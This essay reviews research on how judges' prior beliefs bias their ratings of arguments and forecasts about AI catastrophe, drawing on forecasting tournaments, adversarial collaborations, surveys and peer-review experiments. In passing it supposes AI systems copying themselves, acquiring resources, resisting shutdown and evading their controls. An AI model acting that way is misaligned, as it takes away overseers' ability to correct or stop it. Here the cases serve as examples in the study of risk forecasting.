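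Another difficulty is that real rationales end in probabilities. Many people in the concerned camp put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, which is the sceptic's figure in the example. A judge with that view who applied the calculation would have to mark down a rationale concluding that catastrophe will happen. To justify preferring high-risk rationales, she needs a prior about a different claim, such as that a well-informed person would put the risk above 5%. She might be 80% sure of that, and the calculation would then give the same result as before. But "the true answer" is now the estimate that good reasoning would reach on present evidence, and no future event will show what that estimate was.

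### Soundness and logic

The calculation addresses whether a rationale is sound, not whether its conclusion follows from its premises. The likelihood of a catastrophe bears on soundness because a false conclusion usually means that a premise is false or that the reasoning went wrong.

A sceptic can reasonably judge that the earlier syllogism about AI systems that design their own successors and escape human control is probably unsound. He thinks the conclusion is very unlikely, and if it is false, at least one premise must be false too. But he can't reasonably deny that the conclusion follows from the premises.

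Arguments too long to check in full are a small exception. A reader given ten pages of algebra claiming to prove that 1 equals 2 can be certain of a slip before finding it. However, this is a reason to look harder, and a reader can check every step of a short argument. Edwards and Smith asked only how far a conclusion followed, so students who marked down unwelcome arguments were answering the wrong question, however reasonable their opinions were. The Bayesian defence is stronger for the American studies by Deans-Browne and colleagues, which asked how good an argument was and left people to decide what that meant.

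A rubric for rationales usually mixes two questions. Judges rate whether the probability follows from the stated reasons, which is closer to a question of logic, and whether the rationale is "useful" or "convincing", which encourages them to use everything they know.

### The same argument, weighed by different readers

Baccini and Hartmann use Bayesian reasoning to work out how far an argument should move someone. They measure an argument's force with a ratio, x, which is the argument's probability if its conclusion is false divided by its probability if the conclusion is true. An x of 1 makes the argument irrelevant, and smaller values mean stronger support. The odds on a conclusion are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, and an argument with an x of 1/2 doubles those odds.

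To represent myside bias, they replace x with a *perceived* ratio that depends on the reader's prior, b:

x′ = 2x(1 − b)^γ / [b^γ + (1 − b)^γ]

Here γ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the prior matter more. With γ at 1/2, an argument that doubles the odds for a neutral reader triples them for someone who already gives the conclusion a probability of 0.8, and multiplies them by only 1.5 for someone who gives it 0.2. A neutral reader shows no bias, and readers with firmer beliefs show more, as in the experiments.

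Baccini and Hartmann justify the bias by saying that the reader learns both the argument and the fact that its conclusion, considered in light of the argument, fits her background beliefs. Claims that fit what a person already knows are more often true than claims that don't, so the fit is evidence too. Under certain conditions, a reader who updates on both by the ordinary rule reaches exactly the same result as she would with the biased formula.

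The weak point is that her background beliefs already helped set her prior. Baccini and Hartmann acknowledge this, but reply that their question is whether the conclusion fits *in light of the argument*. Sometimes an argument connects AI risk to something the reader knows about, such as how companies behave under competition, and she may see for the first time that the conclusion fits. But if it seems to fit only because she believed it all along, she is counting the same belief twice.

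Baccini and Hartmann's formula makes a reader's final belief depend on the order in which she reads the arguments. Under Bayes' rule, the order of two pieces of evidence makes no difference, so an argument that doubles the odds and another that halves them should leave a neutral reader at 50%. In their model, with γ again at 1/2, she ends at 55% if she reads the supporting argument first and at 46% if she reads the opposing one first, because the first argument changes how she weighs the second. A contest organiser would not want the result to depend on the order in which judges read the entries.

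### Counting the prior twice

The same problem arises when somebody uses a rating to decide how much weight to give a rationale's conclusion. Suppose the concerned judge from the first example reads one high-risk and one low-risk rationale of equal quality. They should cancel out and leave her at 0.8.

Instead, she first grades the rationales, giving the high-risk one a 0.60 chance of being sound and the low-risk one 0.34, and then updates on each according to its grade. A rationale with a 0.60 chance of being sound will conclude that catastrophe is coming with probability 0.74 if that is true (0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.5) and 0.26 if it is false (0.60 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.5). The high-risk rationale therefore multiplies her odds by about 2.8, while the low-risk one divides them by only about 1.75. Her odds rise from 4 to about 6.5, which is a probability of 0.87. By the same method, the sceptical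 judge's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.13.

The judges moved further apart after reading the same two documents, although the evidence favoured neither of them. This happened because each judge used the prior twice, first in grading the rationales and again in combining the grades with the prior. Each step looks sensible on its own, since the grades were rational and it is rational to pay more attention to rationales that are probably sound.

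An organiser can also count the judges' priors twice. This happens if a report averages the judges' own forecasts with those of whoever wrote the best-rated rationales, because the ratings already partly reflect the judges' opinions. If the report leaves out the judges' forecasts, their priors count only once, but readers may mistake the result for independent support when it partly reflects what the judges already believed.

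Double counting can also result from what a judge read before she started rating. Many people get their view on AI catastrophe from a handful of well-known arguments. Suppose a judge came to believe the risk is high largely because an essay persuaded her that capable AI systems will seek power. She then reads a rationale that repeats the essay's argument, and she rates it highly because its conclusion fits her prior. The soundness calculation treats her prior as a separate check on the rationale, but the prior came largely from the same argument, so that argument is counted twice. The same problem arises when a sceptic who took his confidence from one much-shared rebuttal rates a rationale that repeats it.

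### Telling a prior from a motive

Judges may mark an argument down because they dislike its conclusion, not because they think it improbable, as the defence has assumed so far. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as people being more likely to arrive at conclusions they want to arrive at. Two concerned judges might both give a low-risk rationale 4 out of 10, one because she has followed the research for years and finds the conclusion implausible, the other because he has built a career on the danger being real and doesn't want the conclusion to be true. A reader who saw only the scores couldn't tell which judge had which reason.

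Most experiments can't distinguish them either. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two standard designs. In Outcome Switching, everyone reads about the same methods, but some people learn that the study reached a politically welcome result and others that it reached an unwelcome one. In Party Cues, everyone reads the same information, but the party endorsing it varies. Researchers have often attributed any difference in ratings to political motivation. But switching the result also changes how surprising it is, and switching the party changes how much readers trust the source, and a reader motivated only by accuracy would respond to both changes.

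Deans-Browne and Singmann rearranged the same sentences to support opposite conclusions. Their experiment can't show whether the people who preferred their own side's version wanted it to be right or merely thought it more likely to be right.

Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that researchers can separate the explanations only by manipulating people's motives, and that nobody had yet done so cleanly. Another approach is to find a case where the prior gives no reason to prefer either conclusion. Little and Nunnari describe such an experiment, published by Thaler in 2024. Participants first gave a median estimate for some quantity, meaning that they thought the truth equally likely to lie above or below it. They then received a message placing the truth above or below that estimate, from a source that might be wrong. Since participants thought both answers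 equally likely, the answer could not be a clue to the source's reliability. They still trusted messages more when the messages moved them in the direction they preferred, so the Bayesian defence cannot explain all of the bias in how people judge sources.

Little and Nunnari looked for the same thing in realistic political material but did not find it in their first study. They recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans and asked about six real ballot propositions, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposition had backers in both parties, so they could truthfully show participants supporters from either one. Participants first said how likely they were to vote for a proposition. They then saw its party endorsements and a short reason for or against it, rated how persuasive the reason was, and gave their voting intention again.

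This design measures the effect of a participant's prior separately from the influence of their party. Participants rated reasons that matched their prior about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Those who already knew which party backed the proposition rated reasons for their own party's side slightly higher, and reasons against it moderately lower, than those who did not know. Both results look like bias, but they are also what one would expect from people who sincerely think that they and their party are usually right.

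The key test for a partisan motive compared endorsements shown before the reason with endorsements shown after it. A rational reader who weighs both should reach the same level of support in either order. Someone who distorts reasons to suit a party can only do so after learning where the party stands, so an endorsement should affect them more when it comes first. An endorsement from the participant's own party, rather than the other one, raised support by about 12 points, but this effect was slightly smaller when the endorsement came first, and the data ruled out an increase of even one point. Participants had rated reasons by whether they agreed with them, without showing any sign of a partisan motive.

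In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition themselves, with a bonus for being persuasive. Some learned their side only after reading four pieces of information about the proposition. Among them, those arguing for it ended up about 7 points more supportive than those arguing against it. Among participants who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 points. Here the order mattered, which suggests that having a case to make changed how people took in the information.

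For judges of AI rationales, the second result may be more relevant. Ordinary voters reading about ranked-choice voting have little at stake, and Little and Nunnari chose the propositions partly because the topics were not already partisan. The two researchers tentatively suggest that the people most prone to motivated reasoning are activists, politicians and others who spend their time arguing. A judge who has published essays on AI risk has likewise spent years arguing a position. Still, the participants knew they were about to argue, and nobody has shown that people who argue a position still read like advocates when they grade arguments days later.

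### What people do with their biased ratings

If readers rate arguments by how much they agree with them and then trust their ratings, mixed evidence should move their views further apart, as it did for the two invented judges. Bardolph and Coulson tested this in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* (2017). They gave 124 students at the University of California, San Diego, arguments of about 120 words on topics such as animal testing and assisted suicide. Each student read six arguments for a policy on one topic, six against a policy on another, and three of each on a third.

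The ratings followed the students' opinions, most strongly among those with the most extreme views. But on average, reading supporting arguments then made students more favourable, reading opposing arguments made them less favourable, and reading the mixed set left them about where they had been. Opinions did not polarise. Students tended to move towards the arguments they rated highly, whether or not they had agreed with them beforehand. Those with firm convictions mostly kept their views.

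Bardolph and Coulson take this as strong support for the Bayesian account. The result does count against the idea that people systematically dismiss unwelcome evidence. It is weaker evidence that the ratings were rational, because a student could mark an argument down out of dislike and still let it influence her a little. But it suggests that people don't necessarily count their priors twice when forming their own opinions. An organiser who used the students' ratings as weights would introduce double counting that the students had apparently avoided.

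Researchers could also separate identity from belief by holding the position constant. *The partisan penalty* does this in politics, testing whether partisans think less of the other party's reasons even when they share the stance those reasons support. A version for AI could ask judges who are worried about catastrophe to rate arguments for high risk that appeal to values outside their own circle's. If they marked these down, their prior about catastrophe could not be the explanation, because they would already accept the conclusion.

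None of these tests can detect a motive that shaped only the prior. Someone may have adopted a low or high estimate because friends held it, or because the alternative was frightening, and have reasoned impeccably ever since. Little and Nunnari note that a motive affecting only the prior produces exactly the same updating as an honest prior would, which makes it nearly impossible to detect. An ideological prior can be motivated in this way. The Bayesian defence covers how a judge should use her prior but doesn't address whether she should have held it in the first place.

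### What each side has to concede

Even if ratings mostly record whether the judge agrees with the conclusion, that alone doesn't show that the judge is faulty. Rational judges who disagree about AI should also disagree about which rationales are probably sound, sometimes by a couple of points out of ten. To show bias, a critic needs further evidence, such as a judge denying that a conclusion follows when it plainly does, or an effect larger than the judge's prior can justify.

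Defenders have to accept that a rational rating can be useless to anyone else. The concerned judge's 0.60 was fully rational, but anyone who knew her prior and the assumptions could have calculated it without her reading the rationale, so it carries information only about her. Only what she found by checking the text could help a reader who doesn't share her prior.

Whether a judge's prior belongs in the score depends on what the score is for. A research group with time to check only ten of a hundred rationales for errors might do well to ask judges which ones look suspicious, and let them use everything they believe. A minister who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is would also want the judges' knowledge, but could ask for their probabilities directly and keep them out of the grades, to avoid counting them twice. In a prize for good reasoning, the score should be the same as if the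 writer had reasoned just as carefully from the evidence to the opposite conclusion, so the judge's prior is a nuisance even if it is well founded.

If organisers want the grades to help decide between the two camps, the grades can't include the judges' opinions about catastrophe, because those opinions are what the camps disagree about.

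## What happened when people in each camp weighed arguments about AI risk

People may judge arguments about AI catastrophe differently from arguments about abortion or ranked-choice voting. A direct test would ask concerned and sceptical judges to score the same rationales, some concluding that the risk is high and others that it is low, as in the invented table of four scores. None of the studies covered here did this. Most measured whether arguments changed people's estimates of the risk, rather than how good people thought the arguments were. Two surveys did ask for ratings, but only of texts about the dangers of AI, so nobody rated the case for low risk.

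### Four months of argument

The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament discussed their forecasts for four months in 2022. Bonuses for persuasive rationales gave them a reason to share their best arguments.

The two groups still ended far apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

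These figures measure belief change, not how people rated the arguments. A superforecaster who kept her forecast looks the same in them whether she thought an expert's argument was excellent or worthless.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes several critics who doubted that the arguments had received a proper hearing. One participant noticed that his team wrote fewer comments over the months. Another had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where worry about AI is common, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought recent progress was hype. He had no explanation ready for them. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before.

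The LessWrong reader was probably not alone, since the experts were far more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruist meetup. People in those circles often hear the case for AI risk but may rarely have to defend it to someone who finds it absurd.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Karger and colleagues write that the lack of movement in participants' views would be puzzling if they had been updating by Bayes' rule. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more when they are less likely to be embarrassed by a mistake. That risk is lower for a forecast about 2100 than for one about next year, because the forecaster probably won't have to face the error.

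They report two findings in support. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. These proponents also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The extreme long-range forecasts can be explained without bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than people should give unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates are harder to explain this way. Organisers can check predictions of what other participants will say, and the tournament paid people to get them right, yet the strong proponents erred in the direction of their own opinion. They may have looked only for signs that others agreed with them, but they could also have made the same mistake by spending most of their time with people who share their view.

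Both findings concern the people most worried about AI, so they are not evidence that sceptics also sought confirmation. But the explanation should apply at least as well to sceptics. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to fear being embarrassed before 2100, because each year without a catastrophe seems to support their view a little.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts about AI with events since 2022, using questions that had resolved by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters, the more sceptical group, may therefore have been too quick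 to dismiss arguments about the speed of progress.

That does not make them wrong about the danger, because fast progress could still be safe. The progress also surprised the experts. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

### Eight weeks with the other camp

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and much more support. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

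Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned people took part. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for their rationales. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them.

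Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their estimates, usually questions that would resolve by 2030. Participants also argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if a discussion became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics did extra reading on AI risk, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

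Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no world economy, for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

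Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited policymakers' response. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to AI taking control without a catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error.

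The reasons the concerned group gave suggest that most of their change in belief came from news of what governments had done, though the sceptics' arguments may have had some effect. Using belief change to measure the strength of an argument would therefore have overstated the strength of the sceptics' arguments.

Other adversarial collaborations have also left many participants' beliefs unchanged. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars asked reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had new experimental results to consider, whereas the 2023 participants mostly exchanged arguments about questions that would not resolve for years.

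### Whether the camps understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered several explanations for the disagreement, including the critics' suggestion that the two camps had never properly engaged. At the end of the project, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's list of sceptical arguments closely matched the sceptics' own, including such points as the difficulty of killing every human being. The sceptics also reproduced most of the concerned group's arguments.

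A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics' list of the other side's best arguments omitted one of the concerned group's replies. When sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, the concerned group replied that survival requires many things to go right.

The estimated risk depends heavily on whether a judge assumes that extinction requires several failures or that survival requires several successes. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction takes five independent failures, each with a 50% chance. The chance of extinction is then about 3%. If survival instead takes five independent successes with the same odds, the chance of extinction is about 97%. A judge who thinks in terms of failures will fault a high-risk rationale for not explaining why every failure would happen, while a judge who thinks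 in terms of successes will fault a low-risk rationale for not explaining why every success would happen.

In effect, each camp puts the burden of proof on the other. One reader of the same summary argued that the burden falls on the concerned camp, because sceptics can point to a historical record with no such catastrophe, while concerned people need a longer and more theoretical argument for why the future will be different. Another reader agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so needing one counts against a position.

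The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments were useful for forecasting. A sceptic who applied that standard would give a high-risk rationale a low score. If she also marked down a long theoretical argument that AI will be safe, the low score would not be belief bias, even if it looked like it. Judges' scores for such arguments on unrelated subjects would also help to distinguish belief bias from a consistent standard. The institute lists as a question for further research whether the camps differ in the same way in other debates.

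### Where the disagreement lay

Participants had trouble finding any event before 2030 that would bring the two camps' estimates closer together. The best candidate was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic thought this 1% likely, but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant thought it 25% likely, and would lower their estimate from 25% to about 23% if it did not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each camp, learning whether METR had found this would narrow the 22.7-point gap between their estimates by about 1.2 points.

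This makes it less likely that the dispute will soon resolve itself. But a sceptic who would multiply her estimate by ten after a demonstration is willing to consider evidence for AI risk. She wants a different kind of evidence from the theories in most high-risk rationales.

The camps also agreed more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by then AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

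A judge's camp doesn't show how far she agrees with a particular rationale, and researchers who want to measure an agreement effect would need to allow for this. A sceptic might agree with nearly all of a rationale arguing that AI will eventually do terrible harm, but reject the same rationale once it added "by 2100". Many sceptics even found their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

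The camps differed more clearly in whom they trusted. Participants considered how their forecasts would change if at least three of five named researchers who work on keeping AI under control halved their estimates of the risk. The concerned group would have become much less worried, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts at all. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups largely did not trust each other's analyses. If so, a sceptical judge might mark down a rationale because she recognised the kind of person who wrote it, regardless of its conclusion.

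A participant's prior could also affect how they interpreted a piece of evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when told "an AI resisted being shut down," someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system defying a government, while someone who expects it to be safe may picture a technicality.

But people within each camp disagreed about whether very fast economic growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more or less likely. Ten participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four expected no effect. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others saw it as a warning of what might follow.

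In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run both projects, says he thinks long-term expectations and broader worldviews explain the disagreement better than poor engagement does. He sees no evidence that a thousand hours of discussion would have produced agreement. He adds that readers may disagree. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on each side thought the other had misunderstood them. It may also be easier to summarise an argument than to see why someone finds it convincing.

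### Why an unmoved reader may still be a fair judge

These two projects don't show that people in each camp rated the other's arguments unfairly, partly because equally strong arguments can move people by very different amounts depending on where they start. Suppose a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance reads an argument that multiplies her odds by five. She ends at 0.5% and is still a sceptic. A concerned reader who starts at 25% and reads an equally strong argument for safety ends at about 6%. Both gave the argument they read the same weight, but the concerned reader moved 19 percentage points and the sceptic less than half a point.

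The two groups' changes in 2023 were closer in size when measured in odds than in percentage points. The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, while the sceptics' rose by 0.02 points. In odds, the concerned group's median fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth.

Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% must, to be consistent, give at most a 10% chance that evidence will ever raise her estimate to 1% or more, because a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Anyone who expected the discussions to bring many sceptics up to 5% was in effect assuming that the sceptics had been wrong.

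Readers may also have met the arguments before. If a concerned researcher learned years ago that killing everyone would be hard, his 25% forecast already accounts for it. He can rate a clear statement of the point nine out of ten and still have no reason to change his forecast. A reader whose forecast stayed the same may have been biased, had a strong prior, or already known the argument, and it's impossible to tell which from the forecasts alone.

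### A talk that moved newcomers

One recent study supports the idea that familiar arguments have less effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and the study, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counter-arguments. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

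Of about 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, only 22% raised them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though two people are too few to establish a pattern.

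This again measured belief change, since nobody rated the arguments. People's estimates before the event did not significantly predict who shifted, which might look like evidence against myside bias. If listeners had dismissed arguments that clashed with their beliefs, those who began with low estimates should have moved least.

The survey was not well suited to finding such a difference. The middle answer beforehand was 40% to 60%, so the audience probably included few people as sceptical as those in the 2023 project. People also chose from ranges instead of giving exact numbers. An argument that doubles the odds moves someone at 50% to 67%, which is in the next range, but moves someone at 10% to 18%, which is still in the "5–20%" range. The survey would have recorded a change only for the first person, although both had responded equally. Some people may also have reported higher estimates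 out of politeness to the speaker, and the survey had no comparison group to show how large that effect was.

### Ratings from the American public

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

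One of the eleven arguments was a control. The poll presented it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its actual claim was only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It ranked third for being compelling but third from the bottom for raising people's estimates of the risk, so participants seem to have noticed that it was no reason to expect disaster. They may have found it compelling as an argument about music.

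Average ratings for all eleven arguments fell between 2 and 3, which left little room for differences. Ratings were only loosely related to changes in people's probability estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them.

People's stated probabilities also depended on the answer format. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and others pressed a button for a range. Those who used buttons gave much lower starting estimates, perhaps because two of the buttons, for less than 1% and for 1% to 5%, made low answers seem acceptable. Those who used sliders changed their estimates more often, in both directions, possibly because it is hard to stop a slider in the same place twice. A judge's apparent prior could therefore partly reflect the answer format.

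An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising estimates. The experts it cited put the risk at around 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. It was sensible for participants who trusted the experts and had started above their figure to lower their estimates. Counting only upward movement as success would wrongly score these participants as unpersuaded.

AI Impacts made its data public, including each person's starting probability and their rating. Neither its write-up of the results nor the other work covered here relates the two. The music argument would be the most revealing one to check because it gives no support to the claim that AI threatens humanity. If people with high starting probabilities rated it higher than people with low ones did, they were probably judging the claim rather than the argument.

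The result would still need to be treated cautiously. With 500 people spread over eleven arguments, only about 45 would have read the one about music, and the three answer formats would divide them further. Each person rated a single argument, so a low score could come from a harsh rater. The other ten arguments all pointed towards danger, so nobody could check whether people with low estimates rated arguments for safety more generously.

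In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns had tried something similar with a small group of machine-learning researchers. The researchers read introductory pieces on AI safety and rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They tended to prefer technical pieces written for their own field to more philosophical ones. This fits the 2023 sceptics' impatience with theory, but it could equally reflect a preference for familiar vocabulary. Their agreement with a piece also cannot be used to measure their prior beliefs, because they reported it after reading, and a good piece may have persuaded them.

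### A comparison nobody has made

*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) comes closest to the missing test, but it covers COVID-19 and climate change. Researchers recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about these subjects and had them judge disputed factual claims with help from AI advisers. Because the researchers treated the claims as having right answers, they could measure whether a judge's prior beliefs led to wrong ones. A study of AI catastrophe would have no such answers, so it would have to compare the scores each camp gave to rationales of similar quality on both sides.

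The 2023 collaboration produced some of the material for such a study. Participants from each camp wrote out the best arguments for both high and low risk. If new judges from each camp scored these statements without knowing who had written them, researchers could compare the effect of the conclusion with the effect of the writer's camp. Most of the statements are only a sentence or two long, so someone would have to expand them before they resembled the rationales that judges usually grade.

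## Whether expertise, intelligence or instructions protect a judge

Most people in the experiments on belief were students or members of the public, so organisers might hope to avoid the problem by hiring people who assess arguments for a living. Such judges should be able to recognise good work that reaches the wrong conclusion. This hope has some basis, since experts in judging reasoning did better than novices on Marcoci and colleagues' puzzles.

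But expertise might make judges better at telling strong arguments from weak ones without stopping them from accepting weaker arguments for their own side.

### Scientists judging research

*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes two experiments in which Koehler tested scientists. In the first, he gave advanced graduate students in the sciences weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then had them rate research reports of low or high quality. The students gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their new beliefs, and the effect was larger among those with strong beliefs.

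The issues were fictitious, so nobody had a career or friendships tied to either side. An agreement effect therefore doesn't require an ideological prior, which fits Koehler's Bayesian defence. An organiser also can't solve the problem just by excluding activists, since a newcomer who had read one convincing briefing might show the same effect.

The second experiment used a real dispute, over extrasensory perception. Koehler posted questionnaires to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, according to Ersby (2013) in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*. Each scientist read about an invented but typical telepathy experiment, in which one person tries to send an image to another. Versions differed in whether the result was positive or negative and whether the design was good or bad, for example in how well the experimenters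 had separated the two people. The scientists then answered nine questions on a seven-point scale.

Both camps gave higher ratings to experiments whose results they agreed with. The effect was larger among the sceptics, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.10). If it is real, the sceptics may have been surer of their position. Someone who thinks telepathy is physically impossible has a firmer view than someone who finds the evidence for it fairly good. Sceptics may also be surer in the AI dispute, because a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance leaves much less room for doubt than a concerned judge who gives it 20%. The calculation that divided the invented scores into quality and agreement assumed that both camps were equally biased, and Koehler's result is a reason to doubt that.

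The sceptics still noticed quality. In their written comments, they criticised the well-designed experiment less than the badly designed one, whereas the parapsychologists criticised both equally. In both of Koehler's studies, agreement had less effect on specific judgements than on general ones. Agreement should therefore affect scores less when a rubric consists of narrow questions than when judges rate how convincing a rationale is overall.

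Later studies give mixed results on whether experience helps. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations of Hypothetical*, compared psychologists with undergraduates. Only graduate students and faculty recognised weak experimental results as weak, but prior beliefs influenced the psychologists' evaluations more than the undergraduates'.

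Hermer, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, showed 623 biologists scatterplots of ambiguous relationships and changed only the labels, so that the same dots supported a more or less expected conclusion. More encouragingly, prior beliefs had less influence on the most experienced researchers. Perhaps people form firm opinions early in their training and learn to distrust them only after years of being wrong, which would explain both results. The results could also differ because reading a scatterplot is a much narrower task than evaluating a study.

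The nearest case to AI is a series of studies Plous published in 1991 on how people react to a technological breakdown that stops short of catastrophe. MacCoun reports that Plous gave psychology students, American officer cadets and professional antinuclear activists information about such a breakdown in nuclear technology. As Plous had predicted, opponents of the technology felt less safe after reading it and supporters felt safer. If an AI system evaded its controls for an hour before engineers stopped it, the incident could likewise be read as evidence of danger or of safety, and a judge who knew a lot about it would have more material to support either reading.

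### Referees who saw opposite results

Peer review resembles grading rationales, since referees assess a long argument against a list of criteria. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist journal to referee a short manuscript, and 67 did. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity spoils their interest in it. Critics had begun to argue that it does, while behaviourists made heavy use of rewards to change behaviour.

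Every referee read the same introduction and methods. Some saw results that favoured rewards. For others, Mahoney swapped two of the three groups of children in the graph and tables, so that the results counted against rewards. A third group of referees saw no results. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, except in the last row.

| | Results favoured rewards | Results counted against rewards | No results shown |
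|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Referees who noticed an error | 25% | 71% | 36% |

The error was an accident. The manuscript said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees who read the welcome results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the unwelcome ones. This fits Edwards and Smith's theory that people search harder for faults in conclusions they dislike. It also means that an organiser can't get a fair score by counting only genuine errors, because both versions contained the same genuine error and one group of referees was much more likely to find it.

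Mahoney had asked these referees to apply the journal's own published criteria, but this rubric did not keep the results from affecting their ratings of the methods. Their methodology ratings also correlated at .94 with their recommendations, so separate rubric items may not have produced separate judgements. The referees did not realise how much their ratings depended on who was judging. They expected their methodology ratings to agree with other referees' at about .69, but the actual figure was .03.

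The experiment was small, and Mahoney's confidence interval for the effect of the results on the methodology rating runs from 0.34 to 3.78 points, so the effect could have been slight or very large. He also inferred the referees' views from the journal they reviewed for instead of asking them. A behaviourist with good evidence that rewards work could reasonably have suspected a hidden flaw in a study that found otherwise. That suspicion would justify caution about publishing the study more easily than a lower rating for the same printed methods.

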